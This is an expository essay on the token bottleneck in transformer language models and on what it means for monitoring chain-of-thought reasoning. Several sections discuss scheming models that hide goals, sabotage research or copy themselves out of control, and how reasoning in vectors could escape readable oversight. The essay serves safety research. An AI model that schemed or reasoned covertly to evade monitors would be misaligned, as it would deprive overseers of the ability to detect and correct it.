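# The token bottleneck in language-model reasoning

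## What passes from one step of a language model to the next

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. To produce each token, the model runs its whole computation once, from the first layer to the last, in what researchers call a forward pass. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. In an ordinary transformer, the results of the last layers can get back to the first layers only through the token the model produces, which becomes the next input. This restriction is the token bottleneck.

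Engineers dislike the bottleneck because it wastes work that the model has already done. Many safety researchers would like to keep it because a model that needs many steps to solve a problem has to put some of them into text, which people can read.

### One token through an invented model

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 48 layers, and an internal vector of 4,096 numbers, each 16 bits long. A user has asked it to calculate 17 × 24, and so far it has written "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340". The model now processes the last token, "340", as its next input.

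The model first looks up the token's embedding, a row of 4,096 numbers, in a table with one row for every entry in the vocabulary. This vector then passes through the 48 layers. In each layer, attention compares the vector at the current position with vectors at earlier positions and brings in a weighted mixture of them, so that "340" can take in information from "68" and from the question. A feed-forward network then transforms the result at that position alone. Each layer adds its output to the running vector instead of replacing it, which is why engineers call it a residual stream. The vector after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer.

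After layer 48, the model multiplies its top-layer hidden state by a matrix with 100,000 rows, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose "+" gets a probability of 0.90 and "and" gets 0.04, with the rest spread over the other tokens. The program that runs the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It draws "+", discards the probabilities and the 4,096 numbers of the hidden state, and looks up the embedding of "+" as the next input. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write this route as a chain: top-layer hidden state, probabilities, token, embedding at the next position.

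Besides the token, the model keeps a key-value cache, which stores the vectors from earlier positions that attention needs at later ones, so that they don't have to be recomputed. The cache is far larger than a token, but each layer's results can only feed into higher layers. Layer 31 at a new position reads what layer 30 produced at the old ones. Suppose that layer 30, while processing "340", has already computed the total, 408. At the next position, only layers 31 to 48 can use that result. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call such results "depth-frozen" and point out that the top layer's output never enters the cache. For 408 to go through all 48 layers again, the model must write it out as a token or recompute it lower in the stack.

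The loss occurs in real models. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions such as "who is the mother of the singer of this song?". In some of the failures, the model identified the singer so late that too few layers remained to find the mother. Copying the late vector back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures.

Models get round the problem by writing a chain of thought, which is text they produce for themselves before they answer. Each token in it starts another pass through all the layers, with the earlier results now in the input. Prompting alone can make a model do this, but reasoning models are also trained to do it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain that developers reward the final answer and don't directly supervise the text that leads to it. That text can therefore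 contain things that a developer would have penalised in an answer, such as an intent to misbehave.

### The argument in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known statement of what follows from this. It is a scenario that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its systems overtake human researchers. In March 2027, OpenBrain gives its model "neuralese recurrence and memory". Neuralese is an informal name for reasoning carried in a model's own vectors instead of words, and recurrence means feeding those vectors back into the early layers.

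Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue that although later forward passes can see intermediate results for earlier tokens, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through tokens. A chain of reasoning with more serial operations (operations that must come one after another) than the model has layers must therefore go through tokens. A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 holds log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single out one entry. Each number in the residual stream holds about as many bits, and the residual stream contains thousands of numbers. A model that passed this whole vector back to its early layers could transmit over 1,000 times more information per step. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who can do mathematics, but only slowly, because they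 have to write down every thought to still have it a few minutes later.

The thousandfold figure measures the vector's capacity, and a model might use only part of it. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, records the objection that the vocabulary may already divide the space of vectors along the lines that matter, so that sampling discards little of value. The post also gives a reply, paraphrased from the researcher Eric Drexler, that it would be odd if machines that can use rich vectors thought best in tokens that stand for the sounds of human speech. Arguments from surprise are weak evidence in either direction, so experiments with wider channels have to settle the question.

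*AI 2027* reports that, as far as its authors knew, no leading company had built a model that reasons in neuralese, passing vectors from one step to the next, by April 2025. It guesses that the obstacle was training. When a transformer trains on existing text, it already has every token, so it can process all positions of "This is an example" at once. With feedback, each position needs a vector from the one before it, so the model has to process them in order. *AI 2027* expects the tradeoff to look much better for neuralese by April 2027. It also acknowledges that this may be wrong and that the first systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, in which case people would notice misaligned systems much more easily.

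The technical observation is older and had nothing to do with oversight. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, noted that each layer of a transformer can use only lower-layer results from earlier positions, although the higher-layer results already exist by the time the model generates the next token. Their Feedback Transformer averages the vectors of all layers at each position, with one learned weight per layer, and lets every layer at later positions attend to that average. One test gave the model 100 moves (forward, turn left, turn right) on a small grid and asked where the walker ended up. An ordinary transformer scored 68% and the Feedback Transformer 100%. On short programs with three variables to track, the scores were 33.7% and 99.1%, and doubling the ordinary model from four layers to eight raised its score only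 to 47.4%. They explain that an ordinary transformer has to store each updated position one layer higher than the last, so it eventually runs out of layers. A person could solve the walk easily by writing down the position after every move, and an ordinary transformer can do the same in a chain of thought. The drawback of the Feedback Transformer was that it had to be trained one token at a time. Wang and colleagues call it the pioneering work in this line of research, and Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, list eight later designs besides their own that feed deep results forward from one position to the next, most of which have some way of training in parallel.

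### Three claims in one argument

The argument from "a token holds 16.6 bits" to "a model could plan without our knowing" depends on three separate claims, and evidence for one of them gives little support to the others.

The claim about width is that the channel is narrow, so long reasoning must use text. This follows from the transformer's architecture. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as working memory that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through at some point. Reasoning that fits into one forward pass doesn't have to be written out, though a model may do so anyway. They call the need to write out reasoning necessity and the tendency to do so when it isn't needed propensity, and they concede that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far came from each. A model that writes down its bad intentions out of habit could lose the habit, but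 one that cannot do the task without writing will still be under pressure to write.

Fabien Roger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defines a system as having text bottlenecks if, while it generates an answer, every path of more than 100,000 heavy serial operations (such as matrix multiplications) passes through a format made of discrete symbols that people can understand. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adopts this definition but lowers the limit to 10,000, on the grounds that current reasoning models perform at most about 500 serial operations in a forward pass and 100,000 would already be a large departure from that. Roger's definition requires that people can understand the symbols, but not that the symbols give a true account of the reasoning.

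The second claim, that people can read the text, does not follow from the narrowness of the channel. The 16.6 bits limit how much information a token can carry but not what it means, so a model could in principle use "+" for something unrelated to addition. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this. They think current models are readable because training on human text leaves a strong tendency to use words as people do, and they warn that further training on outcomes alone could weaken this tendency. Some drift is already visible, if the blog Astral Codex Ten is right that certain Chinese models reason in a mixture of English and Chinese and that others have developed their own jargon. Legible text can also leave out important reasoning, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether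 the text contains the reasoning that the answer needed).

The third claim is that a model without the limit could plan unobserved. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with a plot that takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing. A model with 100 layers has to write down a tenth of the plot at a time, which gives a reader a chance to catch it. A model that runs its 100 layers ten times before writing anything leaves no such record, but neither does a model with 1,000 ordinary layers. The risk therefore depends on the amount of processing between one readable step and the next, and feeding vectors back is only one way to increase that amount. The example stopped being hypothetical in September 2026, when a report appeared that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with layers that run more than once per token (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

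I find the third claim the least secure of the three as it stands, because it needs more than a wide channel.

The plan must take long reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require that. They think sabotage probably does, as does a model copying itself out of its developer's control. They consider it less likely that serious harms will require long reasoning as people routinely hand high-stakes tasks to models. Overseers must also be unable to read the vectors, which is largely true today, and the model must have something to hide.

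### Scheming

A model is scheming if it pursues a hidden goal while deliberately appearing to go along with its developers or users, though definitions vary. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, reserves the term for models that perform well in training specifically to gain power for themselves or other AIs later. The annotators' guide in *SchemeArena* (2026) requires both a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power and deliberate concealment. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming more broadly as any covert pursuit of goals that differ from what developers or deployers intend, and includes coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files.

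Carlsmith points out that a scheming model has to reason from its long-term goal to the usefulness of behaving well for now, and has to keep checking for opportunities to escape or defect. A model without such a goal can skip this reasoning. He suggests that developers could deliberately make the extra reasoning harder, for instance by having models rely on scratchpads that people can read. A wider channel between steps would remove that difficulty, since the model could do the same reasoning in vectors and write down only the work it was asked for. How much this matters depends on how long the extra reasoning is. If "behave well, someone may be checking" is enough, it already fits into a single forward pass and the bottleneck doesn't prevent it.

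### The order of tests

Someone evaluating a particular model would first ask whether anything besides the sampled token carries results from the upper layers back to the lower ones, and how many serial operations the model can perform before it must emit a token. The answers determine how much weight to give all later evidence. These are factual questions about the model's design, though the developer may be the only one who can answer them.

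A model's architecture sets an upper limit on what it can do without writing anything, but a given model may fall well short of that limit. Korbak and colleagues call for tests of reasoning within a single forward pass, on agentic tasks as well as puzzles. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets a higher bar for a safety case, in which developers would have to establish that the model cannot cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

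If dangerous work turns out to need text, the judge can then test the text itself. In one test, a second model rates how clear the chain of thought is. In another, the judge alters the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning probably happened elsewhere. In a third, the judge lets the model misbehave in a controlled setting and counts how often a monitor catches it. These results could mislead if the judge hasn't first run the tests without text. Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when a model has no need to think out loud.

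The question about planning comes last because it depends on all the earlier answers. The judge compares the longest stretch of reasoning the model can complete unread with the length of a plan that causes concern, such as sabotaging a piece of research and hiding the sabotage for several days. The judge needs both lengths in the same units, and the first quantities to determine are how much information a token and a hidden state can each hold.

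## Counting the bits in a token and in a hidden state

A token from the hypothetical model's vocabulary can hold 16.6 bits. The model's hidden state can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as much.

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does the same calculation for a smaller model and puts a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as many. The two ratios differ mainly because the vectors differ in width. Doubling the width doubles the ratio, whereas doubling the vocabulary adds one bit to each token. For one token to hold 65,536 bits, the vocabulary would need 2 to the power of 65,536 entries, a number with almost 20,000 digits.

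Tokens limit how much a model can pass on at each step, but the model can store much more over a long text. The invented model has a context of about 100,000 tokens, which can hold up to 1.66 million bits, as much as 25 hidden states. Writing out one hidden state in full would take about 3,950 tokens.

All these figures are upper limits, and in real models tokens and hidden states hold far less. A token holds 16.6 bits only if all 100,000 tokens are equally likely. A hidden state holds 65,536 bits only if it can take on every possible pattern of bits and whatever reads it can tell all the patterns apart.

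### The entropy of reasoning text

A token that everyone expected tells a reader very little. Information theory makes this precise by assigning log₂(1/*p*) bits to an event of probability *p*. Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that could happen, weighted by probability:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

In the multiplication example, the model gave "+" a probability of 0.90 and "and" a probability of 0.04. Drawing "+" yields 0.15 bits and drawing "and" yields 4.6. The average over all tokens, or entropy, is highest if the other 99,998 tokens share the remaining 0.06 equally, but even then it is only 1.6 bits. If just six tokens share it equally, the average is 0.7 bits.

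Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The model was answering questions from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the tokens (50.64%) and above 0.672 at only 20%. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, 0.672 is 0.97 bits.

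These percentages limit the average entropy per token. The four-fifths of tokens with the lowest entropy can add at most 0.3 bits to the average. If the top fifth average 2 bits, the overall average is at most about 0.7 bits. Even if every token in the top fifth reached 17 bits, the overall average would stay below 4 bits.

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. In both studies, the entropy was concentrated in words that change or connect a line of thought, such as "wait" and "but". The most predictable tokens in the AIME answers were word endings, fragments of code and pieces of formulas.

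Entropy also depends on a model's training. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) expresses it as a branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. At the start of an output, this factor could be as high as 12 in a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as low as 1.2 in a version further trained on instructions and human feedback. That is a drop from 3.6 to 0.26 bits per token. Over whole outputs, the further training typically divided the branching factor by two to five, which removes 1 to 2.3 bits per token. The factor also tends to fall as an output gets longer, so most of a long chain of thought lies in the more predictable part.

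Yang and his co-authors sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, which lowers the result somewhat. In the multiplication example, their rule would keep only "+", so the entropy would be zero instead of between 0.7 and 1.6 bits.

The few uncertain tokens seem to matter a great deal in training. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers, but updated it using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. It scored 63.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.8% when trained on all tokens. The same restriction made little difference to a model with 8 billion parameters. They interpret the uncertain tokens as forks, where the choice of token sets the direction of the reasoning. However, *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several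 such studies and finds no consensus on whether high entropy marks a real fork or just uncertainty about what to write.

### How much text one vector can hold

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) looked for the equivalent limit for vectors by trying to store as much text as possible in a single one (*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*). They froze a language model's weights, put one adjustable vector in front of a text, and changed the vector step by step until the model could reproduce the text from it. They optimized a separate vector for each text and counted it as a success if the model correctly predicted at least 99% of the tokens, given the correct preceding tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, managed this for texts of up to 1,568 tokens.

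At 17 bits per token, that would be more than 26,000 bits. But a language model can predict much of an English book without the vector, which only has to supply the rest. Kuratov and his co-authors therefore measured how many bits the model needed to specify the text with the vector and without it. The vector saved about 4,870 bits on passages from old books and about 4,770 on fan fiction that appeared after the model's release. On random words, the model could reproduce only 792 tokens, but the saving was almost the same, at 4,540 bits. The limit therefore seems to depend on the vector and the model, and hardly at all on the text.

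The input vector of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, has 2,048 numbers and could in theory hold 32,768 bits. The measured saving was 2,120 bits, which is 6.5% of that ceiling, or about one bit per number. The saving was only 793 bits for Pythia-1.4B, an older model of similar size whose vector has the same theoretical capacity. Better training apparently lets a model use more information from a vector of the same size.

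These results are better evidence of how much a model can read from a vector than of how much it can write into one. The model extracted thousands of bits from Kuratov's vector at its first layer, which is where a hidden state would arrive if the model fed it back. However, an optimiser adjusted those vectors over many rounds, whereas a reasoning model would have to produce its own in one forward pass. Kuratov and colleagues note that when other researchers trained models to compress text into vectors, they rarely recovered more than about ten tokens per vector without errors. Ten tokens hold at most 170 bits. Those models were trained to compress text rather than to pass on reasoning, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much a model could write for itself.

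Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, allow for this shortfall in their comparison. A written chain of N tokens from a vocabulary of size |V| can convey at most N log₂|V| bits about the reasoning behind it. A model that instead reasons in T steps, each consisting of *g* vectors with *d* numbers, can convey at most

T × *g* × *d* × B_eff

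bits, where B_eff is the number of bits per number that survive noise and limited precision. They don't give B_eff a value. If it is 16, one vector in the invented model has its full 65,536 bits. If it is about 1, as in the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the vector holds some 4,100 bits, or 250 times as much as a token. If the model writes its vectors no better than the trained text compressors did, the advantage shrinks to a factor of ten.

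The range from 10 to 3,900 is wide, and the bits at the upper end might not be very useful. Chen and her co-authors themselves caution that the extra capacity can also fill with noise and accidental correlations.

### Recomputing a hidden state

People who describe the bottleneck often call the part of the hidden state that the token doesn't carry lost information. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a post about reasoning in vectors, says that the steps from the last layer to the sampled token lose almost all the information in that layer. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) similarly claims that in a related kind of model, sampling squeezes the memory between steps into a single token and loses information every time.

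For an ordinary language model, this is misleading. Let *x* be the whole text so far and *h* the hidden state that the model computes from it. The weights are fixed, and a forward pass involves no chance. Randomness enters only when the program draws a token, and that token then becomes part of the text. So *h* is a function of *x*, and anyone who has the text and the weights can calculate it. In the notation of information theory,

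H(*h* | *x*) = 0

which means that no uncertainty about *h* remains once *x* is known. Now let Y be anything that someone might want to predict, such as the correct answer or the model's next move. The information that *h* gives about Y, beyond what *x* already gives, can't exceed the uncertainty about *h* itself:

I(*h*; Y | *x*) ≤ H(*h* | *x*) = 0

Keeping the hidden state therefore adds nothing to the text, in the sense of information that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948.

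In the multiplication example, suppose the program draws "+" and then deletes everything except the text. It can run the model again on the question and "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340" and get the same 4,096 numbers back at every layer, thereby recovering the total of 408 that the model had computed by layer 30. (Rounding may differ slightly on the second run if the computer adds the numbers in another order, but this doesn't lose any information the model had computed.) The program needs the whole text, because if it drops the beginning to make room, it may be unable to reconstruct the states that depended on it.

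Zhou et al.'s argument is stronger for diffusion language models, the subject of their paper. These models start from a masked or noisy sequence and revise it over several passes. Each draft replaces the one before, so a later pass can't always reconstruct an earlier pass's input. An ordinary language model only adds to the end of its text, so every earlier input is still there.

An ordinary model does lose finished work. Suppose the user also wants the remainder when the product is divided by 7, which takes another 30 layers to find. The two calculations need 60 layers in a row, and the model has 48. At the next position, whether the model recomputes 408 or reads it from the key-value cache, only 18 layers are left for the remainder. But if the model writes "408", the next pass has the product at the first layer and can find the remainder, 2, by layer 30. The written token adds no Shannon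 information to what was in the question, but the model couldn't finish the calculation without it.

### Usable information

Shannon's measure doesn't capture this difference because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that accounts for the reader's limits. They give the example of an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. With unlimited computation it could break the code, so by Shannon's measure the encrypted messages are as informative about the opponent's plans as the originals. But an army that can't break the code learns almost nothing from them.

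Their definition starts with a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader is able to carry out. (This *V* has nothing to do with the vocabulary.) Each method takes an input X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. The set must also allow the reader to ignore the input. H_V(Y | X) is the average number of bits of surprise at the true value of Y when the reader uses the best method in the set, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the same average when the reader has no input at all. The usable information in X about Y is the difference:

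I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Usable information equals Shannon information if *V* contains every possible method, but the two can differ sharply if it doesn't. According to the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, no calculation on X can increase its Shannon information about Y. A calculation can, however, increase the usable information, as decrypting a message does. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that these two facts don't conflict, because the calculation only makes existing information easier to use.

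Suppose the invented model receives many multiplication questions and every answer from 0 to 999 is equally likely. Picking out one answer takes about 10 bits. A reader that can multiply gets all 10 from the question. A few layers that can multiply only the final digits can compute that 17 × 24 ends in 8. This cuts the 1,000 possibilities to 100, so the question gives those layers about 3.3 bits of usable information. If the text includes the product, 408, the same layers get all 10 bits.

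A forward pass takes text that already contains all the Shannon information and turns some of that information into a form that a few layers can use. The bottleneck is that, in an ordinary model, each new token can carry at most 16.6 bits of the result to the first layer of the next pass. The key-value cache passes on more, but only to higher layers.

How much this limits the model depends on the size of its intermediate results. A total such as 408 fits into a single token, so the model loses nothing by writing it down and discarding the vector. If the model has instead scored 50 approaches to a problem at 8 bits each, it needs at least 25 tokens to pass on all 400 bits. But if the next step needs only the best approach, six bits are enough to identify it. A channel 3,900 times as wide would therefore help most with tasks in which each step depends on large intermediate results from the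 previous one, and it wouldn't make reasoning 3,900 times as fast.

Feeding the top layer's vector to the first layer would also help only if the early layers could read it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a great deal of information about something, but a particular reader can extract little of it if the encoding is complicated enough. The top layer of an ordinary model has learned to produce vectors from which the next token can be predicted, and the first layer has learned to read embeddings. Connecting the two gives the first layer 65,536 bits of input, but how many it can use depends on further training.

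A limit on the bits each step outputs can also fail to restrict a model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, consider treating any step that outputs only a few bits as a bottleneck, but find the idea delicate. One forward pass could compute thousands of bits and store them in a cache, and the next several thousand passes could read them out with almost no computation. Each pass would stay within the limit, but the model might behave as if there were none. One remedy they suggest is to cap the total number of bits relative to the total amount of computation. They also mention a theoretical argument that a very narrow channel encourages a model to pack as much as it can into each token, which could make the text harder to understand. They leave open whether that argument outweighs the opposing ones.

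### Two mistakes with these numbers

The maximum number of bits in a hidden state should be compared with the maximum for a token, not with the token's average. The invented model's hidden state can hold 65,536 bits, and the start of an answer from a heavily trained model may have an entropy of 0.26 bits per token. Dividing the first by the second gives about 250,000, which describes no real channel. The 4,870 bits from the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B are better compared with the 17 bits that one of its tokens can hold, because both figures measure how much a sender who can choose any input could get across to the model. That ratio is about 290. The token's 0.26 bits has no matching average for the hidden state, whose entropy is zero given the text.

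A token's entropy measures the randomness in drawing it, so it is also a mistake to treat entropy as the size of the message the token carries from the hidden state. Once the text is fixed, the hidden state and the probabilities are fixed too, and only the draw is left to chance. The 0.26 bits, or the 0.7 estimated for the AIME answers, therefore come from the random number generator. If the program always took the most likely token, the entropy would be zero at every step, but the chain of thought would still carry 340, 68 and 408 from one pass to the next. If the program made all tokens equally likely, the entropy would reach 16.6 bits and the text would be gibberish. When Wang and colleagues added randomness only at the tokens that are normally predictable, their model produced nonsense in some cases.

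The random part of a token is useful because later passes can't compute it from the earlier text. When the model could continue with either "thus" or "however", later passes need the token to determine which one the program drew. But the random part only records a choice, and its size doesn't indicate how much finished work the token carries. A model that has just calculated 408 may give that token a probability of 0.99. The draw then has an entropy of about a tenth of a bit, while the early layers of the next pass gain up to 10 bits that they couldn't have computed themselves. The limit on finished work is still the full 16.6 bits per token, even when the text looks predictable.

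## Tracing how earlier work reaches later steps

Attention lets a transformer pass far more than a token from one step to the next. In each of its 48 layers, the invented model stores a key and a value for every position, each made up of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits. That is 48 × 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 6.3 million, bits per position, almost 380,000 times as much as a token can hold. At the end of a 100,000-token context, the cache of keys and values takes up about 79 gigabytes, and the next step can draw on all of it. Many real models store less because their attention heads share keys and values, but their caches are still far larger than the text.

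These figures are correct, but the limit depends on the layer at which the information arrives. Tirosh and colleagues distinguish two channels between positions. Attention leads from a vector at layer ℓ of one position to layer ℓ + 1 of the same position or a later one:

*h*(*i*, ℓ) → *h*(*j*, ℓ + 1), for *i* ≤ *j*

It is wide, but it only leads upward. The only way down is the other channel, the sampled token.

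Wang and colleagues, who built the full-bandwidth transformer, express the same asymmetry as a set. When the model computes layer ℓ at position *t*, the earlier vectors it can reach are

{(*t*′, ℓ′) : *t*′ < *t*, ℓ′ < ℓ}

which means every earlier position, but only the layers below ℓ. Suppose the invented model has processed 1,000 positions. If the embedding counts as layer 0, it has computed 49 vectors at each, or 49,000 in total. At the next position, layer 48 can reach 48,000 of them and layer 5 can reach 5,000. Layer 1 can reach only the 1,000 embeddings, which contain nothing but the text.

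### A result from layer 40

Suppose a 48-layer model is processing a contract and, in layer 40 at position 500, computes that two dates conflict. The remaining eight layers at that position can build on this result, and layer 41 can also read it at any later position, whether 501 or 50,000. But only layers 42 and above can read what layer 41 computes from it, and so on up the stack. Each step that depends on the previous one takes another layer, even at a later position, so the chain reaches the top after eight steps. Another thousand tokens would let the model carry out a thousand different eight-layer calculations on the conflict, but none that needs nine layers in sequence.

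A later position can't reach the result at an earlier layer by starting from a partial result. Whatever layer 20 computed at position 500 is available only from layer 21 upward, so a later position that repeats the same calculation will again reach the result at about layer 40.

If the model writes "conflict", all 48 layers can process that result again. The token doesn't have to contain the dates or the clauses, because the upper layers can still fetch those from the cache. A short token can therefore lead to much more computation, as long as the lower layers need only the information in the token.

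### Two-step questions

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ran the two-step question experiment that Tirosh and colleagues cite. They tested six open models, which had between 32 and 80 layers, with questions such as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". To answer this, a model has to identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. To see when a model had identified Lennon, they copied a hidden state into another prompt that makes the model describe what the state represents. Lennon usually appeared in the early layers, at the end of the words "the performer of *Imagine*". Ono appeared in the middle or upper layers, at the end of the question.

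In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate name first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model went on to answer correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Three other models showed smaller differences in the same direction. In two models, however, the name appeared slightly earlier when the model failed, so a late appearance can't explain every error.

Biran and colleagues then selected questions that the model answered incorrectly even though it could supply both of the needed facts separately. Copying a vector back into a lower layer corrected between 32% and 66% of these failures, depending on the model and the position in the question. The 66% figure comes from Pythia 6.9B, tested on about 200 questions.

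Biran and colleagues reached the figure of 66%, which later papers often repeat, by counting a failure as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has about 500 such pairs. The experiment shows that the model often had a vector that its lower layers could have used, but not that a model with one fixed route from top to bottom would have answered two-thirds of these questions. Biran and colleagues say that the method isn't practical for running a model and that a chain of thought would be far more effective.

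### Chains that outgrow any fixed number of layers

A model with more layers might answer all of these two-step questions without writing anything. Other tasks need more layers as they get longer, so no fixed number is enough. In one such task, a model is given five different cups in a row and a list of instructions, each of which rearranges all five, and has to say where the cups are after N instructions. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible arrangements.

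A forward pass can merge the instructions in pairs instead of carrying them out one at a time, as a person would. It merges instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it merges 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, and then merges the results in the same way. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so N instructions take about log₂ N rounds. A thousand instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. Merging two rearrangements only requires a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, which a feed-forward network of ordinary size could store. But because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough list would still need more rounds than one forward pass can carry out.

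Some tasks that look like chains of steps need only a fixed number of rounds. For example, order doesn't matter when adding up a list of numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, so the model can count how often each number occurs and finish in a few layers, however long the list is. Mathematicians know more complicated tricks for combining rearrangements of up to four objects, but nobody has found one for five.

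*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states the limit in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input's length, and a gate may take any number of inputs and output the majority value. Under certain assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve if each gate has two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

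In 1986, David Barrington proved that the task with five cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A circuit of fixed depth can turn any such problem into a list of rearrangements. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could follow lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class. Most complexity theorists think that they differ, but no one has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ differs even from P, the apparently much larger class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

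The theorem concerns lists that grow without limit, so it rules out very little for a model of a given size. The invented model's context can hold fewer than 100,000 instructions, which take 17 rounds, and its 48 layers allow almost three per round. This calculation doesn't show whether training would lead the model to this method.

Chains without a halving trick limit a real model much sooner. Li and colleagues use repeated squaring as an example: take a number, square it, keep the remainder after division by *p*, and square again. For suitable large values of *p*, cryptographers assume that nobody can get to the end much faster than by doing the squarings in order. If each squaring takes one layer, the invented model gets through at most 48 in a forward pass. (Li and colleagues' own test used primes below 1,000, which don't quite meet the conditions for this assumption.)

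Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task with five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Transformers that wrote down the arrangement after each instruction learned the task well. Written steps also give a model more to learn from in training, so as a control they trained some models to predict the intermediate arrangements without feeding these back as input. These models didn't learn the task, so the benefit came from feeding the intermediate results back in at the bottom of the stack.

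### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it may write before it answers. The table gives the paper's results, with a refinement by Li and colleagues in the second row. The transformer has a fixed number of layers and the input has *n* tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
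|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to *n* | Any task that needs a fixed number of states and one pass over the input, such as the five cups |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, one machine step per token. A Turing machine moves a head along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol under the head, attention adds up all the past moves to get the head's current position, then looks up the last token that wrote something there.

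Li and colleagues prove a related theorem with logic circuits. Each token stands for the output of one gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, the feed-forward network computes the output, and the model writes it down as the next token. With T tokens, the model can evaluate any circuit of T gates, however deep. They explain that writing the output down "resets the 'depth' of the intermediate output in the circuit to 0". Each token in this construction conveys a single bit, so even a channel far narrower than 16.6 bits would remove the limit on depth.

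The second row of the table is more surprising. A few written steps don't help, because a short text can take only a limited number of forms. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, have 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can check them all in parallel and pick the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the number of versions grows polynomially, and TC⁰ allows that many gates.

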